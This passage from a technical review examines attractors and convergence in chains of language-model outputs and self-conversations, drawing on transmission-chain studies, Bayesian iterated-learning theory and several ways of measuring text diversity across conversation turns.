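*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure attractors in language-model chains. It tested six chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. The 20 starting texts were news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. Each model had three tasks, which were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it. Perez and colleagues ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of model, text and task, 1,800 chains in all. At each step the model saw only the instruction and the previous text.

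One starting text was an angry comment to a former friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was still an announcement that the friendship was over, but in calmer words. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended with an appeal for authentic connections, empathy and gratitude. When the task was to continue the text, the chain ended with a tribute to a dead friend whose "laughter and light" would always be a beacon of hope.

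#### Fitting the line

Perez and colleagues measured four properties of each text. A classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1, and a tool based on a list of emotional words rated positivity from −1 to 1. A readability formula estimated difficulty in years of education, and length was the number of characters. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to the results of the 100 chains:

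final value = I + s × initial value.

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. Perez and colleagues then suppose that the final text starts a new chain of 50 steps and that the same line applies again. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating this brings the value closer and closer to a fixed point:

position = I / (1 − s).

They define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. When s is between 0 and 1, this is the fraction of the distance to the fixed point that one chain covers. Suppose I = 0.4 and s = 0.2. The attractor's position is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.8. A text that starts at 1.0 goes to 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6 after one chain and to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 after two. A text that starts at 0 goes to 0.4 and then 0.48.

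A strength of 0.8 describes the pull over a whole chain of 50 steps. If the pull were equally strong at every step, each step would close only about 3% of the remaining distance, a bias that would be hard to notice in a single reply.

Perez and colleagues checked the method by fitting the line to only the first ten steps and comparing the predicted attractors with the texts after 50 steps. On visual inspection, the values had moved in the predicted directions.

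#### What affected attraction

Every combination of model, task and property had a slope between −1 and 1, and therefore an attractor by this definition. The task had a large effect on the strength of attraction, which was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The estimated difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was between 0.22 and 0.42. In a follow-up with the smaller Llama 3 model, Perez and colleagues varied only how much the model could change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom made attraction stronger for every property except length.

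This fits the evidence from self-conversation, where the experimenter gives the copies almost complete freedom. Attractors were also more positive in the more open tasks than in rephrasing, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1.

Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its values quickly gathered close to zero. The larger Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama 3 and Mixtral. When two different models took turns in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors each model had alone.

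Unlike Acerbi and Stubbersfield, Perez and colleagues often found that the distributions kept moving away from where they were after the first step, especially in the open-ended tasks. Ranking the models by their first outputs could also be misleading. In chains that took inspiration from one of the texts, Mistral was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 at first, but by the ninth step Llama was much less toxic than Mistral.

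Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, strengthened attraction when the smaller Llama 3 was rephrasing or taking inspiration, but not when it was continuing a text. This may seem surprising, since more randomness should scatter the results. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of the task. Alternatively, the extra randomness may simply make the final text depend less on the first one, which lowers the slope whether or not the texts become more alike.

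The comparison closest to preference tuning was between the base versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama 3 and their Instruct versions, which have been through the later stages of training. The Instruct versions had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts, and their attraction was stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. For toxicity and positivity, the attractor positions were nearly the same in both versions.

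The positivity result counts against the simple account that base models are neutral and tuning makes chains cheerful. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may already have filtered the base models' training data. But this is a small test of preference tuning, with only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in SFT as well as preference tuning. A list of emotional words also can't distinguish Claude's gratitude from the enthusiasm of an advertisement.

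### How well the method detects attractors

A slope near zero shows that the starting value no longer matters, but not that the outputs have become alike. Suppose each chain ended at a random positivity between −1 and 1, whatever its starting text. The fitted line would be flat, with a position of 0 and a strength of 1. The study's definition would count this as an ideal attractor, even though the final texts would range from very negative to very positive. Researchers therefore also need to check the spread of the final values. Perez and colleagues plot this spread, and for toxicity the values narrow to a peak near zero.

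This matters most for the study's strongest effect. When the task is to continue a text, each step outputs only the new part, so the original text is gone after the first step. The final value would therefore depend little on the starting value even if the chains then wandered in different directions. The follow-up with minor and radical changes is better evidence about freedom because it keeps the rest of the instruction the same, but it still measures only the slope.

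Measurement error can also make attraction look stronger than it is. A word list may give a text too high a positivity score because of a few unusual words. When a model replaces those words, the score falls even if the text is just as positive as before. Random error in the starting scores also flattens the line. If a fifth of their variance is error and the real values do not change, the expected slope is 0.8 instead of 1. This would look like an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average starting value, although there is none.

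The finding that every slope was below one therefore means little. The differences between tasks and models are more convincing, since every task and model used the same starting texts and measures. Perez and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 100 starting texts and with five wordings of each instruction, using the smaller Llama 3, and got similar results.

A single straight line also has only one fixed point, so it cannot represent two attractors. The positivity scores of both Llama 3 models formed two separate peaks. If half the chains ended very positive and half very negative, regardless of how they started, the formula would place the attractor in the middle, where no chain had ended. The method can also miss both attractors. Suppose starting values are spread evenly from −1 to 1, every text that starts below zero ends at −0.8, and every text that starts above zero ends at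 0.8. The slope is then 1.2, and the method would find no attractor.

None of the four properties measures what a text is about, so two chains could end with the same positivity and length even if one ended in a tribute to a dead friend and the other in praise of a board game. The study shows that repeated processing can pull a text's tone and style in a particular direction, but it does not test whether texts on different subjects converge on the same theme.

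A Mistral chain about making the board game xiangqi accessible to disabled players developed repetition similar to the verbatim loops in self-conversation. It went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 it was producing only hashtags with short descriptions. In chains that started from this story, the texts sometimes grew suddenly and later returned to their earlier length. Perez and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an attractor. It is the closest their study comes to testing what happens after a disturbance. They removed the hashtags before their main analysis.

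### From chains to conversations

A transmission chain passes on one text at a time, while a conversation normally keeps its whole history. That history could weaken convergence, because the opening topic stays in the context and the model can return to it at turn 40, which is impossible in a chain of continuations. It could also strengthen convergence, because the model may be responding to 39 thankful messages instead of one. Maiti and colleagues' experiment with base models was closer to a chain, because each model saw only the other's latest message.

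A transcript gets longer with every turn, so a conversation never returns to exactly the same state. An attractor therefore has to be defined using a summary of the conversation, such as the theme or mood of the last few turns. But two conversations can have the same mood at turn 20 and still develop differently because one began with tax law and the other with poetry. The fitted line doesn't account for this history, since it predicts the next value from the current one alone.

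Compaction replaces older turns with the model's own summary, which makes a long conversation more like a transmission chain. ChatGPT also summarized text in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, and it made most of its changes in a single step.

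## Iterated learning: when repetition reveals a model's prior

Cultural attraction theory explains a chain's direction by the biases of whoever rebuilds each message, but it does not predict where the chain will end. A mathematical result about iterated learning does predict the endpoint. In iterated learning, each learner infers something from the previous learner's output and then produces data for the next. Linguists use the idea to study how languages change as they pass from one learner to another.

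*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews computer simulations that began with random pairings of signals and meanings. As simulated learners passed the language on, it became regular, with reusable parts like the words in "cyan pentagon". Each learner heard only part of the language, so an arbitrary expression survived only if the learner happened to hear it, but learners could reconstruct a regular pattern from a few examples. The programmers might still have built the regularity into the learners, so researchers needed learners with explicit biases to settle the question.

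### Why the chain converges to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. In a conversation, the hypothesis could be a theme and the data d a message. After seeing the data, the learner has a posterior:

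P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. It covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including earlier experience and limited memory, and it need not be innate or a conscious belief. For a language model, it would include tendencies learned at every stage of training.

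The result depends on five assumptions:

- Each learner sees only the data that the previous learner produced.
- All learners have the same prior and produce data in the same way.
- Learners know how probable each message is under each hypothesis.
- Each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% gets chosen 70% of the time.
- The chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, and does not just cycle through them in a fixed order.

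Because each learner sees only the latest data, the sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that at some step, each hypothesis has exactly its prior probability. Messages then appear with probability P(d), and a learner who sees d chooses h with probability P(h | d). The probability of h at the next step is therefore

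Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible messages. The last step works because the probabilities of all the messages that h could produce add up to one. Once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there, which makes the prior a stationary distribution. If the chain can also move freely among the hypotheses, it has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point.

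Intuitively, the prior influences every step, while the first message is a single piece of evidence that learners soon stop seeing. Any one chain keeps moving between hypotheses, but in the long run it visits each in proportion to its prior probability. The distribution of messages also converges to the one learners would produce if each picked a hypothesis from the prior and wrote without reading anything first.

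*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) tested the prediction in chains of people, each of whom learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's responses. The chains converged on an equilibrium that reflected the participants' biases.

### An example with two themes

Suppose a model writes about either gratitude, with a prior of 0.6, or gardening, with a prior of 0.4. Each message points to the wrong theme with probability e. At e = 0 the messages always point to the right theme, and at e = 0.5 they carry no information about it.

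When e = 0.2, the posterior for gratitude after a message that points to gratitude is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.857. After a message that points to gardening, the posterior for gratitude is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.273.

A learner on gratitude sends a gratitude message 80% of the time, so the next learner chooses gratitude with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.740. If the current learner is on gardening, the next one chooses gratitude with probability 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.390. A chain on gratitude therefore switches to gardening 26% of the time, while a chain on gardening switches to gratitude 39% of the time. These switches balance when gratitude's share is 0.390 / (0.390 + 0.260) = 0.6, which is its prior probability.

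If every chain starts on gardening, gratitude's share rises from 0 to 0.39, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59 over the first four steps. The share approaches 0.6 for any e strictly between 0 and 1. At e = 0, each chain keeps its starting theme.

The clarity of the messages affects only how fast samplers converge. At e = 0.45, gratitude's share is already 0.594 after one step. The amount of data also affects only the speed. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) analyzed learners who each see examples from a bell curve and estimate its average. If single examples vary as much as the learner's prior does, the estimates move, on average, half the remaining distance to the prior at each step when each learner sees one example, but only about a tenth of it when each sees ten. On this theory, long and specific messages should slow thematic drift.

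### Learners who sharpen the posterior

A learner could instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior. Such maximizers behave very differently from samplers. *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Smith and Kirby, 2008) explains a continuum between the two, proposed by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths in 2007, in which learners choose hypotheses in proportion to the posterior raised to a power r. At r = 1 the learners sample, and as r grows they approach maximizers. A power of 2 works like a temperature of 0.5, except that it applies to whole themes instead of single tokens.

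At e = 0.2, squaring and rescaling the posteriors in the example turns 0.857 into 0.973 and 0.273 into 0.123. At e = 0.45, it turns 0.647 into 0.771 and 0.551 into 0.601. The table shows gratitude's long-run share for each kind of learner.

| Learner | Clear messages (e = 0.2) | Vague messages (e = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples the posterior | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Squares the posterior, then samples | 0.598 | 0.689 |
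| Chooses the maximum | 0.5 | 1 |

When messages are clear, a maximizer adopts whichever theme the latest message points to. Mistakes are equally common in both directions, so the themes end up with equal shares even though the prior favors gratitude. Once e is above 0.4, a gardening message is too weak to overcome the prior, so every learner chooses gratitude.

Sharpening therefore amplifies a preference only when the messages constrain the next learner weakly, as they probably do in aimless talk. A reply such as "What a fascinating thought" could fit almost any conversation, whereas a question about capital gains tax leaves little doubt about the subject.

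The effect can be much larger when there are more possibilities. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths simulated languages with four meanings, each expressed in one of four ways, which gives 256 possible languages. Four of these express every meaning the same way. The learners were maximizers with a weak preference for regularity, and their prior gave those four languages a combined probability of about 2%. The four languages' long-run share was 58% when each learner saw ten examples and 84% when each saw three.

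Smith and Kirby's results show that the strength of a preference can have no effect on the outcome. In a smaller model, a weak bias gave one regular language a prior of about 4% and a strong bias gave it 10%. Samplers ended at those same percentages, but maximizers ended at 25% in both cases because only the ranking of the hypotheses mattered.

How often a model reaches an end state is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it prefers that state. Claude Sonnet 4 made consciousness its main topic in 72% of its self-conversations, but that could reflect a strong preference or a mild one that sharpening had amplified. Preference tuning could both change which themes a model favors and sharpen its choices among them.

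A researcher could separate these explanations by changing how much each message constrains the next. Looser constraints should speed up convergence without changing where it ends if the models are samplers, but should also move the end point if they are sharpened learners. In Perez and colleagues' telephone-game study, more open-ended tasks had stronger and more positive attractors, which fits sharpening better. But changing the task may also change the prior, since a model's likely outputs when continuing a story differ from those when rephrasing it.

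### Using chains to measure a model's prior

If a chain ends at the learners' prior, researchers can find that prior by running a chain. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. For example, they told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it into the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at a temperature of 1.

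The lifespan chains settled after about two steps, while chains about film earnings took 11. The most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. But GPT-4 gave more realistic estimates of the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they have modern lifespans in mind. Zhu and Griffiths also used the method on questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid when asked directly, and got a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI.

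Zhu and Griffiths tested whether these distributions were priors by using one of them to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes and effects, and found modest support. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, but a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely, did nearly as well, at 0.85. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlation was 0.79 with the elicited prior and 0.72 with the uniform one, although the elicited prior's typical error was slightly larger.

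In Zhu and Griffiths's coin experiment, GPT-4 was given the number of heads in 10 flips and predicted the number in 100 more. A program then simulated 10 new flips at the predicted rate for the next round. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails, similar to the pattern in earlier human chains. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted GPT-4's results as showing its prior, but the results turned out to have another explanation.

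Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no such expectation would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model always repeats the proportion it has just seen, so that 3 heads in 10 leads it to predict 30 in 100. The next 10 flips might by luck contain 4 heads, and the 10 after that 6. If a set ever comes up all heads or all tails, the model predicts that side for all 100 flips and the chain can never change again. Every chain eventually gets stuck at one extreme purely by chance, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

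Varying the starting value can show whether a model samples from a posterior or only repeats proportions. In a chain that only repeats proportions, a start of 3 heads in 10 leads to all heads 30% of the time, and a start of 7 does so 70% of the time. If the model samples from a posterior, the starting value should stop mattering.

GPT-4o-mini failed the check. Its end points followed the starting values almost exactly as the proportion-repeating rule predicts, even at a temperature of 1. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every starting value, and Llama 3.1 70B settled toward the low end. On a question about lifespans, all the models Cui and Yu tested converged from any starting value. The same model can therefore behave like a sampler on one question and almost deterministically on another. These models are old, but the problem with the method doesn't depend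 on their age.

A model can also pass the check without sampling. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could escape from all tails but not from all heads. This small bias at one extreme determined where every chain ended, although the model did not generally favor heads. The maximizers in the two-theme example also end on gratitude from any start when messages are vague. Agreement among conversations that began differently is good evidence of an attractor, but the attractor's location may be weak evidence of how much the model favors it.

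### What models write with almost no prompt

According to the theorem, the messages in a long chain should resemble what the learners would write without reading anything first. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, came close to measuring such unprompted writing. They gave 16 open-weight models short, topic-neutral openings such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." and collected 16,000 samples from each model. The models had all been through the later stages of training, but Kwon and Zou left out the chat template and let them continue the text. One of the 16, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, labeled the topics of all the samples, including its own.

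The topics ranged widely, with 123 categories of at least 50 samples each, but the model families had clear preferences. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models favored literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, more than any other family, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. When Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel part of the data, the main differences between the families remained.

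These preferences resemble the themes of self-conversation only loosely. GPT-OSS's tendency to write about algorithms recalls the frameworks and version numbers that copies of GPT-5.2 produced, but these are different models from the same developer, and career planning is a different subject from programming. The study did not include Claude, so it can't show whether Claude's talk of consciousness matches what it writes unprompted. Kwon and Zou did not run self-conversations with any of their models, so their data can't be used to compare the two distributions directly.

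Self-conversations also seem much more concentrated on a few topics. Llama's most common topic accounted for less than a tenth of its samples, while several of the Claude models had one topic in half or more of their conversations. A chain of samplers should end with as much variety as the prior contains. Conversation could be sharpening the preferences, but the difference could also come from the models, the labels or the missing template.

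A model's prior over topics depends heavily on whether the prompt uses the chat template. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models to write a metaphor about time. With the template, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, even though each model's weights were the same. For self-conversation, the relevant prior is the one the model has when it answers as an assistant.

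With the template, the models often responded to neutral openings by asking what the user wanted, as in "What would you like to think through step by step?" When two copies answer each other this way, their messages contain almost no information about a topic. Sharpening amplifies small preferences most under these conditions.

The samples that went wrong were the most like self-conversation. About 6.8% of them got stuck repeating a phrase, usually until they reached the length limit. Polite expressions such as "let me know" and "thank" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive samples and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. In one, GPT-OSS repeatedly wrote "You're welcome!", wished the reader a fantastic day, thanked them and offered more help.

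This complicates the explanation that farewell loops occur because each copy has to answer the other. GPT-OSS had no partner here, and its end token would have ended the sample. Having to reply may prolong a farewell, but the model already tends to write closing courtesies on its own. Without the template, though, it also lacks the usual cues for when an answer is over.

### How conversations depart from the theory

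In the theorem, each learner sees only the latest message, but a chat model normally sees the whole conversation. In the two-theme example, a sampler could reread every message at each turn and treat them all as evidence about one fixed theme. As its own messages accumulate, it would eventually become almost certain of one theme and remain so.

The first message permanently affects which theme the conversation settles on. The sampler draws each new message from its current predictions, so on average the message leaves those predictions unchanged. The chance of ending on gratitude therefore equals the posterior probability of gratitude after the first message. At e = 0.2, that is 86% if the first message is about gratitude and 27% if it is about gardening. In a chain without memory, it would be 60% either way.

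On this account, a conversation that opens with "feel free to pursue whatever you want" would end near the prior because the opening gives the model so little information, so it would not need to converge to get there. A conversation with a definite task should usually stay on it and become harder to divert over time. Opus 4 did the opposite in the audit where it began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing about a gateless gate. Such late changes suggest that the model doesn't treat a topic as permanent, which fits the text it learned from, where topics run out.

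Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that history can also break the link between the prior and the outcome when learners get their data from several individuals instead of one. Zhu and Griffiths's experiments avoid this problem because each prompt contains only the latest data.

When a model talks to itself, both copies have the same fixed weights. This makes the assumption of a common prior more realistic than it is for people, at least if the copies have the same instructions. Because the weights are fixed, the copies can learn only in context, meaning that the text they receive changes their responses but not their weights. Zhu and Griffiths cite evidence that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference, but they name their assumption that it does as a limitation of their method.

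When different models converse, they don't share a common prior. *When extremists win*, a study of chains whose learners have different biases, found that the learners with the most extreme biases often distort the outcome. The result may then match neither the group's average nor any individual in it. If this carries over to chatbots, a pair such as Claude and Grok could end on themes that neither would favor alone.

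Finally, a chat model writes by computing probabilities for the next token, without explicitly inferring a theme first. In the elicitation experiments, GPT-4 gave a hypothesis, such as a lifespan, and a program generated the next data from it by a known rule. In a conversation, the model performs both steps at once, and its replies need not follow from any consistent set of probabilities over themes. A memoryless chain of replies could still have a stationary distribution, but that distribution might not be a prior in the Bayesian sense.

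A chain may also get stuck in practice. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid one token of a sentence and had BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, replace it. Some chains kept the same sentence for 5,000 rounds, because a phrase like "Papua New Guinea" is hard to change one word at a time. Yamakoshi and colleagues then gave each round a 0.1% chance of erasing the sentence and starting over. The samples represented BERT's wider preferences only with these restarts, because the stuck chains mostly showed where they had happened to stop. Exchanges of farewells could mislead researchers in the same way if they count the final turns as evidence of the topics a model most prefers.

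## How to measure convergence across turns

A researcher testing for convergence and attraction must measure three things separately. Suppose they run 50 conversations of 40 turns, each with a different opening.

- Variety within a conversation is how much the last few replies in one transcript differ from each other. It is low when the conversation has fallen into a loop.
- Variety between conversations is how much the 50 replies at the same turn differ. If it falls between turn 1 and turn 40, the conversations are converging.
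- Return is whether a settled conversation goes back to its theme after someone changes the subject. An attractor needs this as well as convergence.

If 50 conversations each repeat a sentence about their own topic, there is almost no variety within each conversation but a great deal between them. If all 50 keep finding new ways to discuss gratitude, each conversation has more variety, but they differ less from one another. Perez and colleagues fitted a line to estimate an attractor's position and strength, but it doesn't directly measure either kind of variety because it only relates the end of a chain to its start.

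### Embedding distances

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For the replies x₁ to xₙ at turn t, the mean pairwise distance is

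D(t) = the average of 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of conversations.

If D(t) falls, the replies are becoming more alike on average, but D(t) alone doesn't show whether they are converging on a few distinct endings. Suppose 25 conversations end in the same thank-you note and 25 end in the same list of version numbers. If the two texts are unrelated, D is 0.51. D would be almost the same, 0.5, if all 50 endings were different and every pair was half similar.

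Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier research, did well on simulated points, but its average correlation with the true ranking roughly halved on Wikipedia sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The best measure on real text, Graph Entropy, builds a network of the texts and summarizes its structure. These rankings may not carry over to 50 long replies, since the benchmark used single sentences in far larger collections.

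### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that can tell the two cases above apart. It estimates how many completely different texts a collection is worth. The researcher puts the similarity of every pair into an n × n table, with ones on the diagonal, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ of this table are never negative and add up to one. They show how much of the collection lies along each independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

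Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they are all unrelated. For example, if four replies form two pairs of identical texts, and the pairs have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2. The 50 conversations with two endings also score 2, while the 50 that are all half similar to one another score about 13.5.

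The score cannot exceed the number of texts, so each turn needs the same number of conversations. It also depends heavily on the encoder. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.92 with the encoder DeBERTa but 0.11 with mpnet, which had been trained to compare sentences. If every pair among 50 replies had the average cosine, the replies would score 1.7 with DeBERTa and about 44 with mpnet. A low score is therefore evidence of convergence only if unrelated texts score higher with the same encoder.

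### Topic labels

Neither of these measures reveals what the conversations have come to share. For that, a researcher can have another language model, called a judge, label the topic of each reply. If q is the share of conversations with a given label, the chance that two random conversations have different labels is approximately

1 − Σ q².

One way to measure convergence is to label the topic of each conversation at a given turn, then calculate the probability that two conversations drawn at random, with replacement, have different labels. If all 50 conversations start on different topics, this probability is 0.98. If 45 of them end on gratitude and the remaining five end on five other topics, it falls to 0.19. Counting distinct labels would be less informative, because the count tends to rise as the experimenter adds conversations.

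d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use the same formula for variety among correct solutions to puzzles and programming problems. A program decides whether two solutions are the same, so rewording can't pass for a new solution. No program can do this for themes, and the result depends on how finely the judge divides them, as with the Claude models' talk of consciousness. Researchers should therefore fix the categories before they read the endings and report both a coarse and a fine version.

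Judges also have biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists biases based on an answer's position, length and sentiment, and a preference for the judge's own writing. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), changing only the stated author changed the scores. Claude rated a text higher when a label attributed it to a rival model, and Gemini rated it lower. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varied between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another. These studies concern quality scores. Topic labels are probably less vulnerable, but ratings of warmth or flattery are closer to quality scores and need more caution.

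### Compression ratio

A compression ratio, the measure used to compare GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, is the factor by which a file compressor shrinks a text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that it captures much the same information as slower counts of overlapping phrases. It works well for detecting verbatim loops, which Maiti and colleagues had to identify by reading the transcripts. Compressing each transcript separately measures repetition within a conversation, and compressing all the replies from turn 40 together measures repetition between conversations.

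The ratio misses a theme that recurs in different words. "Thank you for this" and "I'm grateful for our exchange" share a subject but almost no words. Karouzos and colleagues found that tuned models' answers were closer in meaning to one another than the base model's were, though their vocabulary was usually at least as varied. Longer texts also tend to compress better because they contain more earlier material to reuse, so the samples should be the same length.

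### Comparing whole turns

A distribution test asks whether the replies at two turns could have come from the same source. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), for which the researcher chooses a similarity function k, called a kernel. For replies X from turn 10 and Y from turn 40,

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y.

This value is near zero if replies from different turns are as similar as replies from the same turn. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a permutation test, which pools the texts, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the value, and repeats this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language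 Models* (2025) uses a similar test on a model's outputs. It also reports the observed value as the size of the effect, which is useful because a large sample can make a trivial change statistically significant.

Free shuffling assumes that the texts are interchangeable, but two replies from the same conversation are not independent. For such pairs, the researcher should swap turn labels only within each conversation.

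The kernel determines what the test can detect, as *Model Equality Testing* (2024) points out. That study compared texts token by token, which works well for detecting that a company has altered its model, but here it would mostly detect differences in wording. If the kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, MMD² is the squared distance between the two turns' average embeddings, so the test would miss 50 replies that became more similar while their average stayed the same.

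A significant result also shows only that the replies changed, and they could have become more varied. Even if turns 30 and 40 look the same overall, individual conversations may still be changing themes. In the two-theme example from iterated learning, gratitude's share settles at 60% while individual chains keep switching between gratitude and gardening.

### Debates between models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure where conversations end up and how one model influences another. Two models debated for 20 turns on each of 20 topics, such as school uniforms, the death penalty and Pokémon Go. System prompts placed them in an online forum and gave one a reason to support a proposition and the other a reason to oppose it. Every debate opened with a neutral message that mentioned both sides.

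In Ko and Geiping's debates, the two debaters were either copies of one model (self-play, their term for self-conversation) or different models (mixed play). Seven models took part in both, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. Claude 4.5 Opus took part only in self-play, for 10 turns, because of its cost.

Ko and Geiping embedded each reply and subtracted the average embedding of all replies on the same topic. This topic-centering removes much of the influence of the debate's subject and leaves differences due to the model, its role and its partner. In two-dimensional plots, all the models' self-play debates started in one region and then moved to separate regions, one for each model, which Ko and Geiping call "attractor-like basins".

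#### Are the basins separate?

To check that the regions are distinct, Ko and Geiping computed a basin separation score for each model. The score is the average squared distance between the model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final replies from their center. All eight models scored above one, which Ko and Geiping read as a sign that the nearest other model is farther away than the model's own spread.

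But two models that ended in exactly the same place would also score above one. If W is a model's spread and μ its center, the average squared distance between the final replies of models A and B is

W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

Dividing by W(A) gives

1 + [W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²] / W(A),

which can't be less than one. It equals 2 for two clusters that coincide and have the same spread, and four of the eight models score below that.

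Ko and Geiping's appendix has two more useful statistics. The centroid score measures the rival's distance from the model's center. This removes the automatic 1 but still includes the rival's spread, so coinciding clusters of equal spread score 1. The F-ratio compares the variation among all the models' centers with one model's spread. The table adds the gap between the two centers alone, which can be calculated from the published figures.

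| Model | Basin score | Centroid score | Squared gap between centers ÷ own spread | F-ratio | Spread at the last turn ÷ spread at turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 1.09 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
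| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

Only Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku have a gap larger than their spread, and only three models have an F-ratio above one. The published F-ratios may be too high, because they use 0.29 for the variation between centers, while the distances used to calculate the gap column imply at most about 0.17.

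The models do end in different places on average, though a single model's debates also end far apart from each other. With 20 topics per model, chance alone would leave small gaps between the models' centers, but the actual gaps are roughly 5 to 16 times larger. Two clusters can overlap in most of an embedding's 384 dimensions and still differ reliably in a few.

#### Do different topics converge?

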